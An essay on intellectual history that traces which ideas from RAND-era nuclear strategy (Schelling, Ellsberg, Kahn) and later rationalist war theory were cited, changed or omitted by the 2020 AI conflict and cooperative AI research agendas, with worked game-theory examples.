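# From Cold War Strategic Theory to AI Conflict Research: What Was Cited, Changed and Left Out

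## The two literatures and how a borrowing is traced

Strategic theory studies how parties with partly opposed interests threaten, bargain and fight when the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Its nuclear-age form took shape in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, much of it among people at or near the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. They asked how a government could make use of weapons it would be mad to fire, and how two governments with such weapons could avoid a war that neither wanted. From the late 2010s, a different group of researchers, worried about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, took up a similar problem. They asked how to keep powerful AI systems, or the people and states using them, from destroying in a conflict what they could have divided. These researchers knew some of the earlier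 work, but it is harder than the resemblance suggests to establish how much they took from it, by what route, and what they left out.

"RAND-era strategic theory" means writing on threats, deterrence and nuclear war from about 1950 to 1968 by people who worked for RAND or had ties to it, whoever published it. The central figure, the economist Thomas Schelling, became an adjunct fellow at RAND in 1956, spent a year there full-time after leaving Yale, and took a chair at Harvard in 1958. Harvard University Press published his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which gathers articles he had published since 1957, so searching a bibliography for the word "RAND" would miss it. Daniel Ellsberg's discussion of coercive threats, dated 1968, comes at the end of the period. Glenn Snyder's 1971 comparison of game models in international politics falls outside it, and so does rationalist war theory,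 the later study of why states that weigh costs and benefits still fight when a settlement would leave both better off.

### Who wrote the agendas

An AI conflict agenda is a published research programme on preventing destructive conflict or failed cooperation between advanced AI systems or the actors using them. Two appeared in 2020, eleven months apart.

Clifton wrote the January 2020 paper *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to the *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the institute was founded in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020.

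CLR's interest in bargaining theory came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, with a particular stress on suffering. In *Our Mission*, Gloor wrote that the aim of CLR's predecessor was to find out how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. Someone who has that aim and expects AI to shape the future will look for ways AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale (CLR's term is "s-risk"). Conflict between powerful systems is an obvious candidate, because threats against what another party values do the most damage when they are carried out.

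Clifton's own case reads more like economics. His subject is "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He argues that failed bargaining is wasteful, and that the waste may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Machines may also differ from people in how well they can make commitments, modify themselves and model one another, so a theory built for human societies may need revising. He adds that the same failures could happen among humans who have only narrow but powerful AI tools, so his case doesn't depend on AI systems becoming independent agents.

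The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved on to newer agendas, including one on safe Pareto improvements and another on the personas that language models take on in training. Safe Pareto improvements are changes in how a game is played that leave every party at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. On its *Research* page, CLR still describes the 2020 agenda as influential, especially on the work on safe Pareto improvements.

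The December agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), came from a different group. Seven of its eight authors worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the eighth, Allan Dafoe, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted machine learning researchers to work less on games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and more on situations where agents could do better together. The longtermist motive is less prominent here. Their two worked examples are self-driving cars and COVID-19, and nuclear war and disarmament appear in a list of other global problems. But they argue that early work matters more because cooperation rests on norms and protocols that are hard to change once AI systems are in use everywhere, and they thank Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers closely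 associated with concern for the long-run future. Dafoe's centre, in a notice with the same title, credits the paper with the creation of a $15 million foundation, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was announced in May 2021 with money from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit.

### Two games and a threat

Both literatures rely on a few small games. The tables below use Clifton's numbers. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

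Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting gives 0 instead of −1, and if the other defects, it gives −2 instead of −3. So both defect and get −2 each, though both would have preferred the −1 they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Political scientists have long read arms races this way. Both sides would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons.

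Chicken:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Defect | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can cooperate by swerving or defect by driving on. The best reply to a driver who won't swerve is to swerve, since swerving yields −1 and driving on yields −10. That gives two equilibria in which one player drives on and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one where they drive on. Clifton borrows two measures that distinguish Chicken from the Prisoner's Dilemma. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and "fear" is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. Both are 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken greed is still 1 but fear is −9, so players are tempted to drive on only by the hope that the other will swerve.

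Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each driver picks at random. With these payoffs, each drives on one time in ten. Against such an opponent, swerving earns −0.1 on average, and so does driving on (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so neither driver can gain by changing. The two crash once in a hundred games. If the crash is a hundred times worse, at −1,000, each drives on once in a thousand games, and they crash once in a million. Players in this equilibrium respond to a worse crash by driving on so much less often that their expected loss shrinks. If losses are to grow with the power of the parties, as Clifton fears, they must come mainly from two players who each pursue the equilibrium they prefer, or who each commit to driving on before learning what the other did.

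Tying one's hands matters because of a problem with threats. Suppose a threatener can use a threat to demand something from a target. If it does, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. Clifton describes this sequence and elsewhere gives payoffs for a compressed version. Those payoffs fit the full sequence if a dropped threat leaves both parties where they began.

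| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat, target refuses, threat carried out | −10 | −2 |
| Threat, target refuses, threat dropped | 0 | 0 |

One Nash equilibrium looks like successful extortion. The threatener plans to threaten and to punish any refusal, and the target plans to give in. Neither gains by changing plans alone, because the target would lose 10 instead of 5 by refusing, and the threatener already collects 5 without having to punish anyone.

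But once the target has refused, punishment can't change the refusal and would lower the threatener's payoff by 2, while dropping the matter would lower it by nothing. A threatener who compares those payoffs at that moment will drop the matter. The target can foresee this, so it refuses and loses nothing. Subgame perfection rules out the extortion by requiring the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, which is roughly the part of the game that remains from any given point on. The plan to punish a refusal fails that test. In a one-shot game between players who reason this way, a threat is not believable if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, and nobody carries one out.

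People do carry out threats that hurt them. Someone who expects to meet the same target again may punish once to build a reputation. In experiments, people also commonly reject an insultingly small share of a sum of money, even though they then get nothing. The threatener can also change the last step in advance by making it worse to back down. If backing down would mean losing 3, for example by forfeiting a bond, then punishing at −2 becomes the better choice, so the target does best to give in and the threat works. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe, and in 1960 Schelling wrote about how to make one.

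### Evidence of a borrowing

Similar problems produce similar answers, so that game's resemblance to Schelling's work doesn't prove that its ideas came from him. Four things can be stronger evidence of borrowing than resemblance: direct citation, citation through a later text, use of a concept without attribution, and personal contact.

Direct citation is the clearest evidence of a borrowing. Clifton's discussion of credible commitment, for example, refers readers to *The Strategy of Conflict* on how to achieve credibility.

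An idea can also arrive through a later text. Dafoe and colleagues report the claim that cooperation between rational agents fails only where there is a problem of information or commitment, citing the political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006). If Fearon and Powell built on Schelling, some of his ideas may have reached the AI paper through them. Such a borrowing is harder to show than a direct citation, because the later text has to depend on the earlier one and the AI researchers have to have used the part that does.

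Unattributed use of a concept shows that the idea was in circulation, but rarely shows where the writer found it. Clifton, for example, remarks that a player of Chicken has reason to commit early by conspicuously throwing out the steering wheel. Writers on nuclear strategy were using that image in the 1960s, but Clifton names none of them beside it. The work he cites there is a 2019 forum post on AI systems that race to commit themselves. By then the image was widely known, and he could have met it in a lecture or a textbook. The "doomsday devices" he mentions a few lines later could have come from the cinema. Even that source would lead back to the strategists, since Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) grew out of conversations between Kubrick, the novelist Peter George and Schelling.

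Personal contact can be traced through acknowledgements and board memberships. Dafoe and colleagues thank Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies how states signal and bargain, so at least one person who knew crisis bargaining theory well contributed to the paper, though we can't tell from the acknowledgements what he said. The two groups that wrote the agendas are also linked. Clifton and Dafoe are both listed as trustees in the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, a page of the British charity register. Clifton was appointed in June 2025, some months after he stepped down as director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, so this link cannot explain anything either man wrote in 2020. It also isn't contact with anyone from RAND. Schelling died in December 2016, more than three years before the first agenda came out.

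Even a direct citation shows only that the author knew of a work and thought it relevant. Influence means that the author would have written something different without it. Clifton cites Schelling in a sentence that also cites four works on games in which commitment is possible. The surrounding reasoning would hold without Schelling, because the remedy (removing the option of backing down) follows from the game itself. Some works are cited as warnings, as when Clifton cites *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, for the view that some applications of formal methods to Cold War strategy did more harm than good. Better evidence of influence is something that the older source explains and the problem alone does not, such as a distinctive term, a worked example, a repeated mistake, or the author's own testimony.

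Dafoe and colleagues counted citations in papers on multi-agent problems, using keywords to sort the papers roughly by whether the agents' interests clashed. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. These counts are decent evidence of what a field focuses on, but they can't show what a given author took from a given book.

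Absence from a bibliography is even weaker evidence. Authors leave out what they take to be common knowledge, what they absorbed from teachers, and what a recent review article covers for them. An omission becomes informative when an author discusses the problem that the missing work treats and cites other people on it. Even then, it may show only that the author found those other people more useful. Dates can also mislead. Clifton lists Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* under 2017, the year of a new edition, so a reader who sorted Clifton's references by year would mistake a book first published in 1976 for recent work.

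## Threats, commitment and surprise attack in strategic theory, 1950–1968

### Game theory at RAND

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of game theory in 1944. In 1950 the field's firmest results concerned games of pure conflict, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. In January of that year two RAND mathematicians, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, tried a different sort of game on a pair of players, as Roth (1993) describes in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The pair played the game below a hundred times and communicated only through their moves. Payoffs are in US cents, with the row player's first.

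| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

The row player does better with row 2 and the column player does better with column 1, whatever the other picks. The lower left cell is therefore the only equilibrium, and over a hundred rounds it pays the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents. If they had stayed in the upper right cell, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. This is an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker later made up the story about prisoners to explain the game.

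The players finished with 40 and 65 cents, or $1.05 together. Equilibrium play would have earned them a total of 50 cents, and full cooperation $1.50. Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not tend to play equilibrium strategies and are more inclined to split the difference. John Nash, whose equilibrium they were testing, objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game, in which a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. He remarked that such strategies are very nearly in equilibrium over a hundred rounds, and fully in equilibrium if nobody knows when play will stop. One pair of players is too little evidence to decide who was right. But if Nash was, the players' cooperation may have rested on the threat of losing the other's cooperation in all later rounds.

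Nash treated threats directly in "Two-Person Cooperative Games", which he wrote as a RAND paper in 1950 and published in 1953. In his model, each side first names what it will do if talks fail, and then they bargain. Nash argued that rational bargainers will choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, measured from the outcome if both threats were carried out. If they are dividing money that both value alike, they gain equally.

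Suppose two parties can share 10 if they agree. If failure would leave both at 0, each gets 5. Now suppose the first party can threaten something that would leave it at −2 and the other party at −6 if they fail to agree. An agreement is then worth 18 more than failure, and each should gain 9, so the first party ends up with 7 and the second with 3. The threat helps the first party because it would hurt the second more. The second will look for a threat of its own that narrows the difference. The threats determine how the 10 is divided, even though neither is carried out.

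All this depends on both sides being unable to back out of their threats. Nash pointed out that people generally would not want to carry out their threats for their own sake, and he simply assumed that the players had to. Schelling took up the question of how anyone comes to be bound in this way.

### Bargaining power through giving up options

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that most conflicts are bargaining situations, in which each side's success depends on what the other decides and some outcomes are bad for both. Schelling had assumed readers already knew that conflict and common interest were not separable. In a 1980 preface, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former minister in Britain's post-war Labour government, who said he had thought of them as separable until he read the book.

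He also assumed that the parties calculate, and acknowledged that he did so because assuming rational behaviour makes theory easier to produce. He left open, to be judged later, whether the theory describes real behaviour or caricatures it. Psychological critics of deterrence later judged it harshly.

Schelling begins his chapter on bargaining by observing that there is usually a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. At any point in that range, at least one side would concede a little more if it had to. If both sides know this, nothing in the situation determines where they will stop. Schelling argues that a side can avoid further concessions by making itself unable to concede.

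Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what it is worth to the buyer, so bluffing won't work. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and lets the seller see this. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, he has to accept that price. The bet works without deception because it changes the buyer's actual incentives.

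Schelling himself points out that the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third person refuses, the seller can sell at $16,000, and the third person collects nothing. So a contract often just shifts the bargaining to the third person, and it helps the buyer only to the extent that the third person is hard to reach or persuade.

A party can also commit itself by delegating. A principal can send an agent with instructions the agent cannot change, then stay out of reach until time runs out. Or the principal can hand the matter to someone with different incentives. A motorist's threat to sue over a dented car may not be believed, but an insurance company's will be, because the company has to protect its reputation for later cases. A party can also use its reputation without an agent. Union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the leaders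 would lose their posts if they accepted less than they demanded. Governments make public statements that leave them no room for concessions. These methods need an audience, so a party without one has reason to ask for secret talks.

The military equivalent is to burn the bridges behind one's own army. The defenders then have nowhere to retreat, so an enemy can no longer frighten them away. Schelling saw the same logic in stationing a small force where it could not escape, because its presence commits its government to fight.

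Commitment matters even more for the kind of threat described earlier, which would hurt the threatener if carried out. Schelling adds that such a threat needn't promise more harm to the target than to the threatener. A driver can threaten to smash his new car into an old one, and the threat works if the other driver believes him. Nash's bargainers would gain nothing from such a threat, because it would hurt them more than the other side. The results differ because Nash has both sides bargain on equal terms from the point their threats have fixed, whereas Schelling's threatener makes a final demand that the target can only accept or refuse. In an appendix to the book, Schelling argues that game theory should abandon its assumption of symmetry.

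The target of a threat can act before the threat arrives, since nobody can deter what has already happened. It can also make itself unreachable or appear too obstinate to care. Schelling suggests, not very seriously, a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper had nobody to send his demand to. The target has to do any of this before the threatener commits himself, because being unreachable doesn't help once he can no longer withdraw the threat.

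Schelling thought commitment could be dangerous. He imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. The first person to attach them to an offer wins, because the other can only accept or lose the deal. If the parties bargain by letter, an offer binds when its writer signs it but becomes known only when it arrives. Each may sign before receiving the other's letter, leaving both bound to incompatible demands. Writers on AI would later call this a commitment race. Schelling adds that people who see the danger may hold back from committing themselves. Outside his imaginary society, firm commitments are also hard to make, and most are ambiguous or only sometimes available. After a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, but different ways of undoing it favour different sides, and they may not manage it.

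One remedy is to divide a threat into smaller ones. A government that misspends some of its foreign aid may not take seriously a threat to cut off all of it, because doing so would hurt both sides so much. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is believable, and the donor can prove it by carrying it out the first few times.

Promises can be divided in the same way. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each is tempted to let the other go first and then keep the money. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. A promise, like a threat, needs some way to bind the person who makes it, and sometimes there is none. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner if the prisoner could bind himself not to inform. The prisoner, who is just as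 eager to make that promise binding, might confess to a past crime or even commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

### Where bargainers stop

A commitment is hard to believe unless it is to a position that stands out from the alternatives. A union can credibly refuse to go below $2.00 an hour, but hardly anyone would believe that it could not move from $2.0714. Schelling noticed that bargainers favour round numbers, precedents and simple principles even when their interests give them no reason to, and he set out to explain why.

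Thomas Schelling asked people to match the choice of somebody they could not talk to. When they had to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to say where in New York they would go to meet a stranger who was also trying to meet them, an absolute majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone picked noon. When he asked 41 people to divide $100 into two piles so as to match a partner's division, 36 split it evenly. These answers are now called focal points, options that stand out so plainly that each person expects the other to expect them. Logic only partly determines which option becomes a focal point. It has to be conspicuous to the people involved and should preferably be unique, as when people given a map with one house and many crossroads went to the house.

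Roth notes that the questions were hypothetical and that Schelling himself called his sample unscientific. Schelling suspected that so many respondents chose Grand Central because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. The experiment therefore shows that people can often coordinate without talking, but it gives little evidence of how often a different group would do so or what they would choose.

Schelling claimed, more boldly, that focal points guide people even when their interests differ. Suppose two players each get a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Heads pays the first player $3 and the second $2, and tails pays the reverse. If they choose at random, they match half the time and expect $1.25 each, less than the $2 either would get by matching on the less favoured side. They are likely to settle on whichever side stands out, and the player who preferred the other goes along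 because the alternative is nothing. Schelling applied this to limited war. Two armies that can't or won't negotiate may still stop at the same line if the map shows only one that both would recognise.

Being unable to communicate can even be an advantage. Two parachutists must find each other, and both dislike walking. One announces that he will wait where he is, and that his radio can send but not receive. The other cannot argue, so he does all the walking.

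### How likely must punishment be?

Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, quantified credibility. In 1959 he gave a series of public lectures in Boston titled "The Art of Coercion". RAND's page for *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) dates the opening lecture to 10 March 1959, and the library record dates the RAND paper to July 1968. The argument is therefore older than Schelling's book, although its publication date makes it look like a late contribution. When a Harvard student newspaper reported one of the lectures as a commentary on the Berlin crisis, Ellsberg wrote in to say that all six were an abstract analysis of threats in bargaining.

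The victim and the threatener in the lecture have much the same choices as the players in the threat game set out earlier. In that game, the target loses 5 by yielding, nothing by refusing and going unpunished, and 10 by refusing and being punished. If the target thinks the chance of punishment is *p*, it expects to lose 10*p* on average by refusing. It therefore does better to yield when *p* is above one half, and is indifferent when *p* is exactly one half.

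That threshold is the critical risk. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the term for a government deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack, but the sum is the same. For a target of blackmail it comes to this:

critical risk = (loss from yielding − loss from refusing unpunished) ÷ (loss from refusing and being punished − loss from refusing unpunished)

With the numbers above, the critical risk is (5 − 0) ÷ (10 − 0), or one half. If the threatener asks for less, so that the target loses only 2 by yielding, the critical risk falls to one fifth. If the demand stays at 5 but the punishment rises to 100, it falls to one twentieth. A threatener can therefore make up for weak credibility with a modest demand or a severe punishment, as long as the greater punishment does not make the threat harder to believe. A target can also benefit from having more to lose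 by giving in. If it would lose 12 by yielding and only 10 by being punished, the critical risk is above 1, and even the certainty of that punishment would not make it yield.

The threatener runs a risk as well. In the earlier game, he gains 5 if the target yields and loses 2 if he has to punish. If he binds himself to punish any refusal, he gains on average only if the target's chance of yielding is above two in seven.

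Ellsberg lists four ways a threatener can raise the target's estimate of *p*. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or seem irrational. Ellsberg observes that Hitler, for one, had the advantage of being irrational. Since the payoffs and risks that count are those the victim perceives, Ellsberg ended by calling successful blackmail an art. An important limit of the formula is that a threatener can use it to work out what a target with given beliefs and values should do, but not to measure those beliefs and values.

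### Threats that leave something to chance

A nuclear threat carries an enormous punishment but has very little credibility, because the enemy knows that no government wants to start a war that will destroy it. But such a large punishment makes the critical risk, the chance of war above which the enemy would rather comply, tiny. The threatener therefore only needs to make a small chance of war believable.

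Schelling argued that saying "we may attack" is not enough to make a threat believable, because it shows that the threatener still has a choice, and the target can guess what he will choose. The threat is believable when the final decision is partly out of his control. In a crisis, forces go on alert, people are tired and frightened, and radar operators misread signals, so war could start without anyone deciding to start it. If Soviet leaders thought an aggressive move would raise that chance, they had a reason to hold back, even if they were sure that Washington would never choose war over the issue at stake.

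Schelling reinterpreted limited war as a way of raising the risk of a larger one. American troops in Europe might not be able to stop a Soviet army, but a battle there would be hard to keep small. He described the troops as a series of trip wires, each with its own chance of setting off the larger war, and the chance rose as the enemy moved from one to the next. The threatener also loses less from misjudging his opponent if he threatens only a chance of war. If he has threatened certain war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, he must start the war or lose his credibility. If he has threatened a one-in-twenty chance, the odds are nineteen to one that both escape. Escaping would not show that the risk was safe to take, just as, in Schelling's comparison, surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

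Schelling also distinguished here between two kinds of threat. You may be able to deter an enemy from advancing by burning the bridges behind you and waiting, but to compel him to retreat you have to start something, such as a fire in the grass behind you when the wind is blowing towards him. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling named the second kind of threat "compellence". A deterrent threat can stand for years untested, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The threatener must also say how far the target has to go, and persuade it that the pressure will stop once it gets there. Compliance is also harder to disguise, because a government that withdraws under threat does so visibly, whereas one that hasn't invaded can claim that it never meant to.

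Risk is useful for compellence because a threatener can create a risk of disaster without causing the disaster itself. If one man in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, he creates a real chance that both will drown, which lasts until the other picks up the oars. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells a similar example from *Arms and Influence*, in which two mountaineers roped together quarrel at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where he might slip.

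The method depends on the opponent responding quickly, because the risk accumulates. A 1 per cent risk of disaster each week becomes about 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year. The opponent may also decide to wait and see who loses his nerve first. Schelling admits this, and claims only that the threatener is better off in a contest of nerves than in a position where he loses by default. His ideal device was a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel would spin once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war, and the owner could not switch the device off until the other side complied.

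Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, had described a cruder machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine could kill everyone on Earth, and was wired to sensors and a computer that would set it off if, say, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. A Doomsday Machine would be about as frightening and inexorable as a deterrent can be, but nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill everyone. Kahn rejected it, and used it to argue against people who thought that making war as terrible and automatic as possible would keep them safe. In Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, the machine's builders have also kept it secret, so it can't deter anybody. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn also used the image of the discarded steering wheel, and noted that the trick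 fails if the other driver isn't looking or has thrown out his own wheel.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Mutual fear of surprise attack, as well as threats, could lead to nuclear war. Suppose a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar, and both would be glad if the burglar just left. Each may still shoot because he thinks the other might, or because he thinks the other thinks he might, and so on. Schelling (1958) examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He wanted to know whether these fears could build on one another when both parties were perfectly rational.

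He began with a game like this one:

| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Hold back | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Peace is best for both players, so a player who trusts the other to hold back will hold back too. Now suppose that a player who decides to hold back may still attack through madness, mischief or a mistake, and that both players know the probability of this. If it is 0.2 for each, two players who decide to hold back get 0.64 on average, because the probability that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 and the gains and losses from lone attacks cancel out. A player who attacks while the other means to hold back gets 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, on average. So both hold back, and war is no more likely than the accidents alone make it. If the probability is 0.8 for each, holding back yields 0.04 and attacking yields 0.1, so both attack.

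With these payoffs, the threshold is one half. Below it, fear of the other player's fear adds nothing. If either player is above it, war is certain, because the player in greater danger attacks in self-defence and the other, knowing this, attacks too. Schelling had been looking for a spiral in which each player's fear feeds the other's, but the model produces an abrupt change at the threshold.

Schelling got his spiral by adding a warning system. Any such system can mistake a flock of seagulls for bombers, or bombers for seagulls. A government that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. The other government sees this, grows more afraid too, and loosens its own rules. Each adjustment is reasonable, and neither government has decided to attack. Suppose that each side's chance of attacking by mistake goes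 up by half of any rise in the other's. An initial rise of one percentage point on one side then grows to about 1.33 points on that side and 0.67 on the other, and goes no further. If each side responds more than one for one, the chances keep rising.

The model implies that a government that can't make its enemy less nervous may be better off reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even paying to improve the enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. He and Morton Halperin soon turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of arms control.

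A surprise attack is tempting when it might destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter, who directed RAND's research on strategic air power, disputed a common assumption of the 1950s that this problem had disappeared because both sides had the bomb. He argued that a country deters a nuclear attack only with the forces it could still use after suffering one. Those forces have to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and do enough damage when they arrive. A bomber fleet parked on a few known airfields might fail at the first step, however much destruction it could cause if it took off unharmed. Ellsberg reports Wohlstetter as arguing that American retaliation after a surprise attack might do the Soviet Union less damage than it had suffered in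 past wars.

Ellsberg's 1960 paper puts numbers on this, again using the critical risk. A Soviet government that strikes first takes a fairly predictable loss from whatever American forces survive. If it waits, it may have peace, or it may be struck first and lose much more. The target of blackmail faces the same kind of choice, with yielding in place of attacking. Suppose peace is worth 0 to the Soviet government and being struck first means a loss of 100. If American forces are so well protected that it would lose 95 by striking first, it should wait unless it thinks an American attack is at least 95 per cent likely. If they are so exposed that it would lose only 10, a 10 per cent likelihood is enough to justify striking. The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reported the same warning from the third of his lectures in 1959.

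The formula implies that the plan to put American medium-range missiles in Europe could weaken deterrence, contrary to the usual view that more missiles meant more retaliation and therefore more deterrence. These missiles were slow to fire and stood unprotected at fixed sites, so a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, and they would add little to the retaliation it faced. They would be formidable if the United States fired first, which made waiting more dangerous for the Soviet government and lowered its critical risk. They also gave the United States more to gain from striking first, so Soviet leaders would have had reason to think an American attack more likely, while a smaller likelihood was now enough to provoke them. Missiles on submarines, which an attacker can't easily find, have the opposite effect.

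Kahn, by contrast, wanted the United States to have the ability to launch a strong first strike, because he thought this would deter the Soviet Union from provocations short of a direct attack on the United States. He called this Type II deterrence. Ellsberg replied that a force which made an American first strike more attractive would also make the Soviet Union more afraid of one, and so more likely to attack the United States directly.

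## Why rational states go to war: theory from 1978 to 2011

Schelling and Ellsberg usually asked how a government that wanted something from another could make a threat work. From the late 1970s, political scientists increasingly asked why, if war harms both sides, they don't settle beforehand on roughly the terms the war would have produced. The answers make up rationalist war theory, and include a short list of causes that AI researchers later took up. The theory began with a problem Schelling had also worked on, the fear that a peaceful neighbour might attack.

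### When one state's security frightens another

A state that buys weapons only to protect itself may frighten its neighbours, because it could use the same weapons to attack them. The neighbours then arm too, and the first state is no safer than before. John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis (1978) asked in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* why it is sometimes severe and sometimes mild. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the dilemma is the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security drive each other into competition.

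Jervis began with the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when they do well under mutual cooperation and badly under mutual hostility, and when each expects the other to cooperate. These conditions don't help if the game is played only once, because each state still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. They matter when the same states meet repeatedly, or when each would rather cooperate with a cooperative state than exploit it, as in Schelling's game of surprise attack.

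Two further conditions, which depend on geography and technology, are whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell arming for defence apart from preparing an attack. Together they give four possible situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive forces look like offensive ones | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like a threat, and waiting is risky | The dilemma remains, but states can often be safe without endangering each other |
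| Defensive forces look different | Aggression is tempting, but an aggressor's weapons give it away | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

The American missiles in Europe that worried Ellsberg fit the left-hand column, because they were most useful if fired first. Jervis's scheme extends this reasoning to forts, armies and mountain ranges. It also explains why the lack of a world government, which is constant, can produce much more fear in one decade than in another.

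### The bargaining range

The usual accounts of the security dilemma overlook that a frightened state could still offer its neighbour a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this objection and extended it to most other explanations of war between states that weigh costs and benefits. The fact that nothing prevents war, or that a state expects to gain more from fighting than it will lose, doesn't explain why the two sides fail to reach a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a settlement always exists, whereas political scientists had commonly assumed that there might not be one.

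Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>. On average, A gets *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Now suppose they agree that A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* is more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, or in other words if *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. So both prefer any share between these limits:

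*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists whenever war costs anything.

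An uneven balance of power shifts the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. A state holding less than any deal in the range would give it has a reason to fight, but its opponent has a reason to concede enough to stop it. The costs are relative to what the prize is worth to each side, so a government that cares little about a border district has a high cost of war over it, even if few of its soldiers would die.

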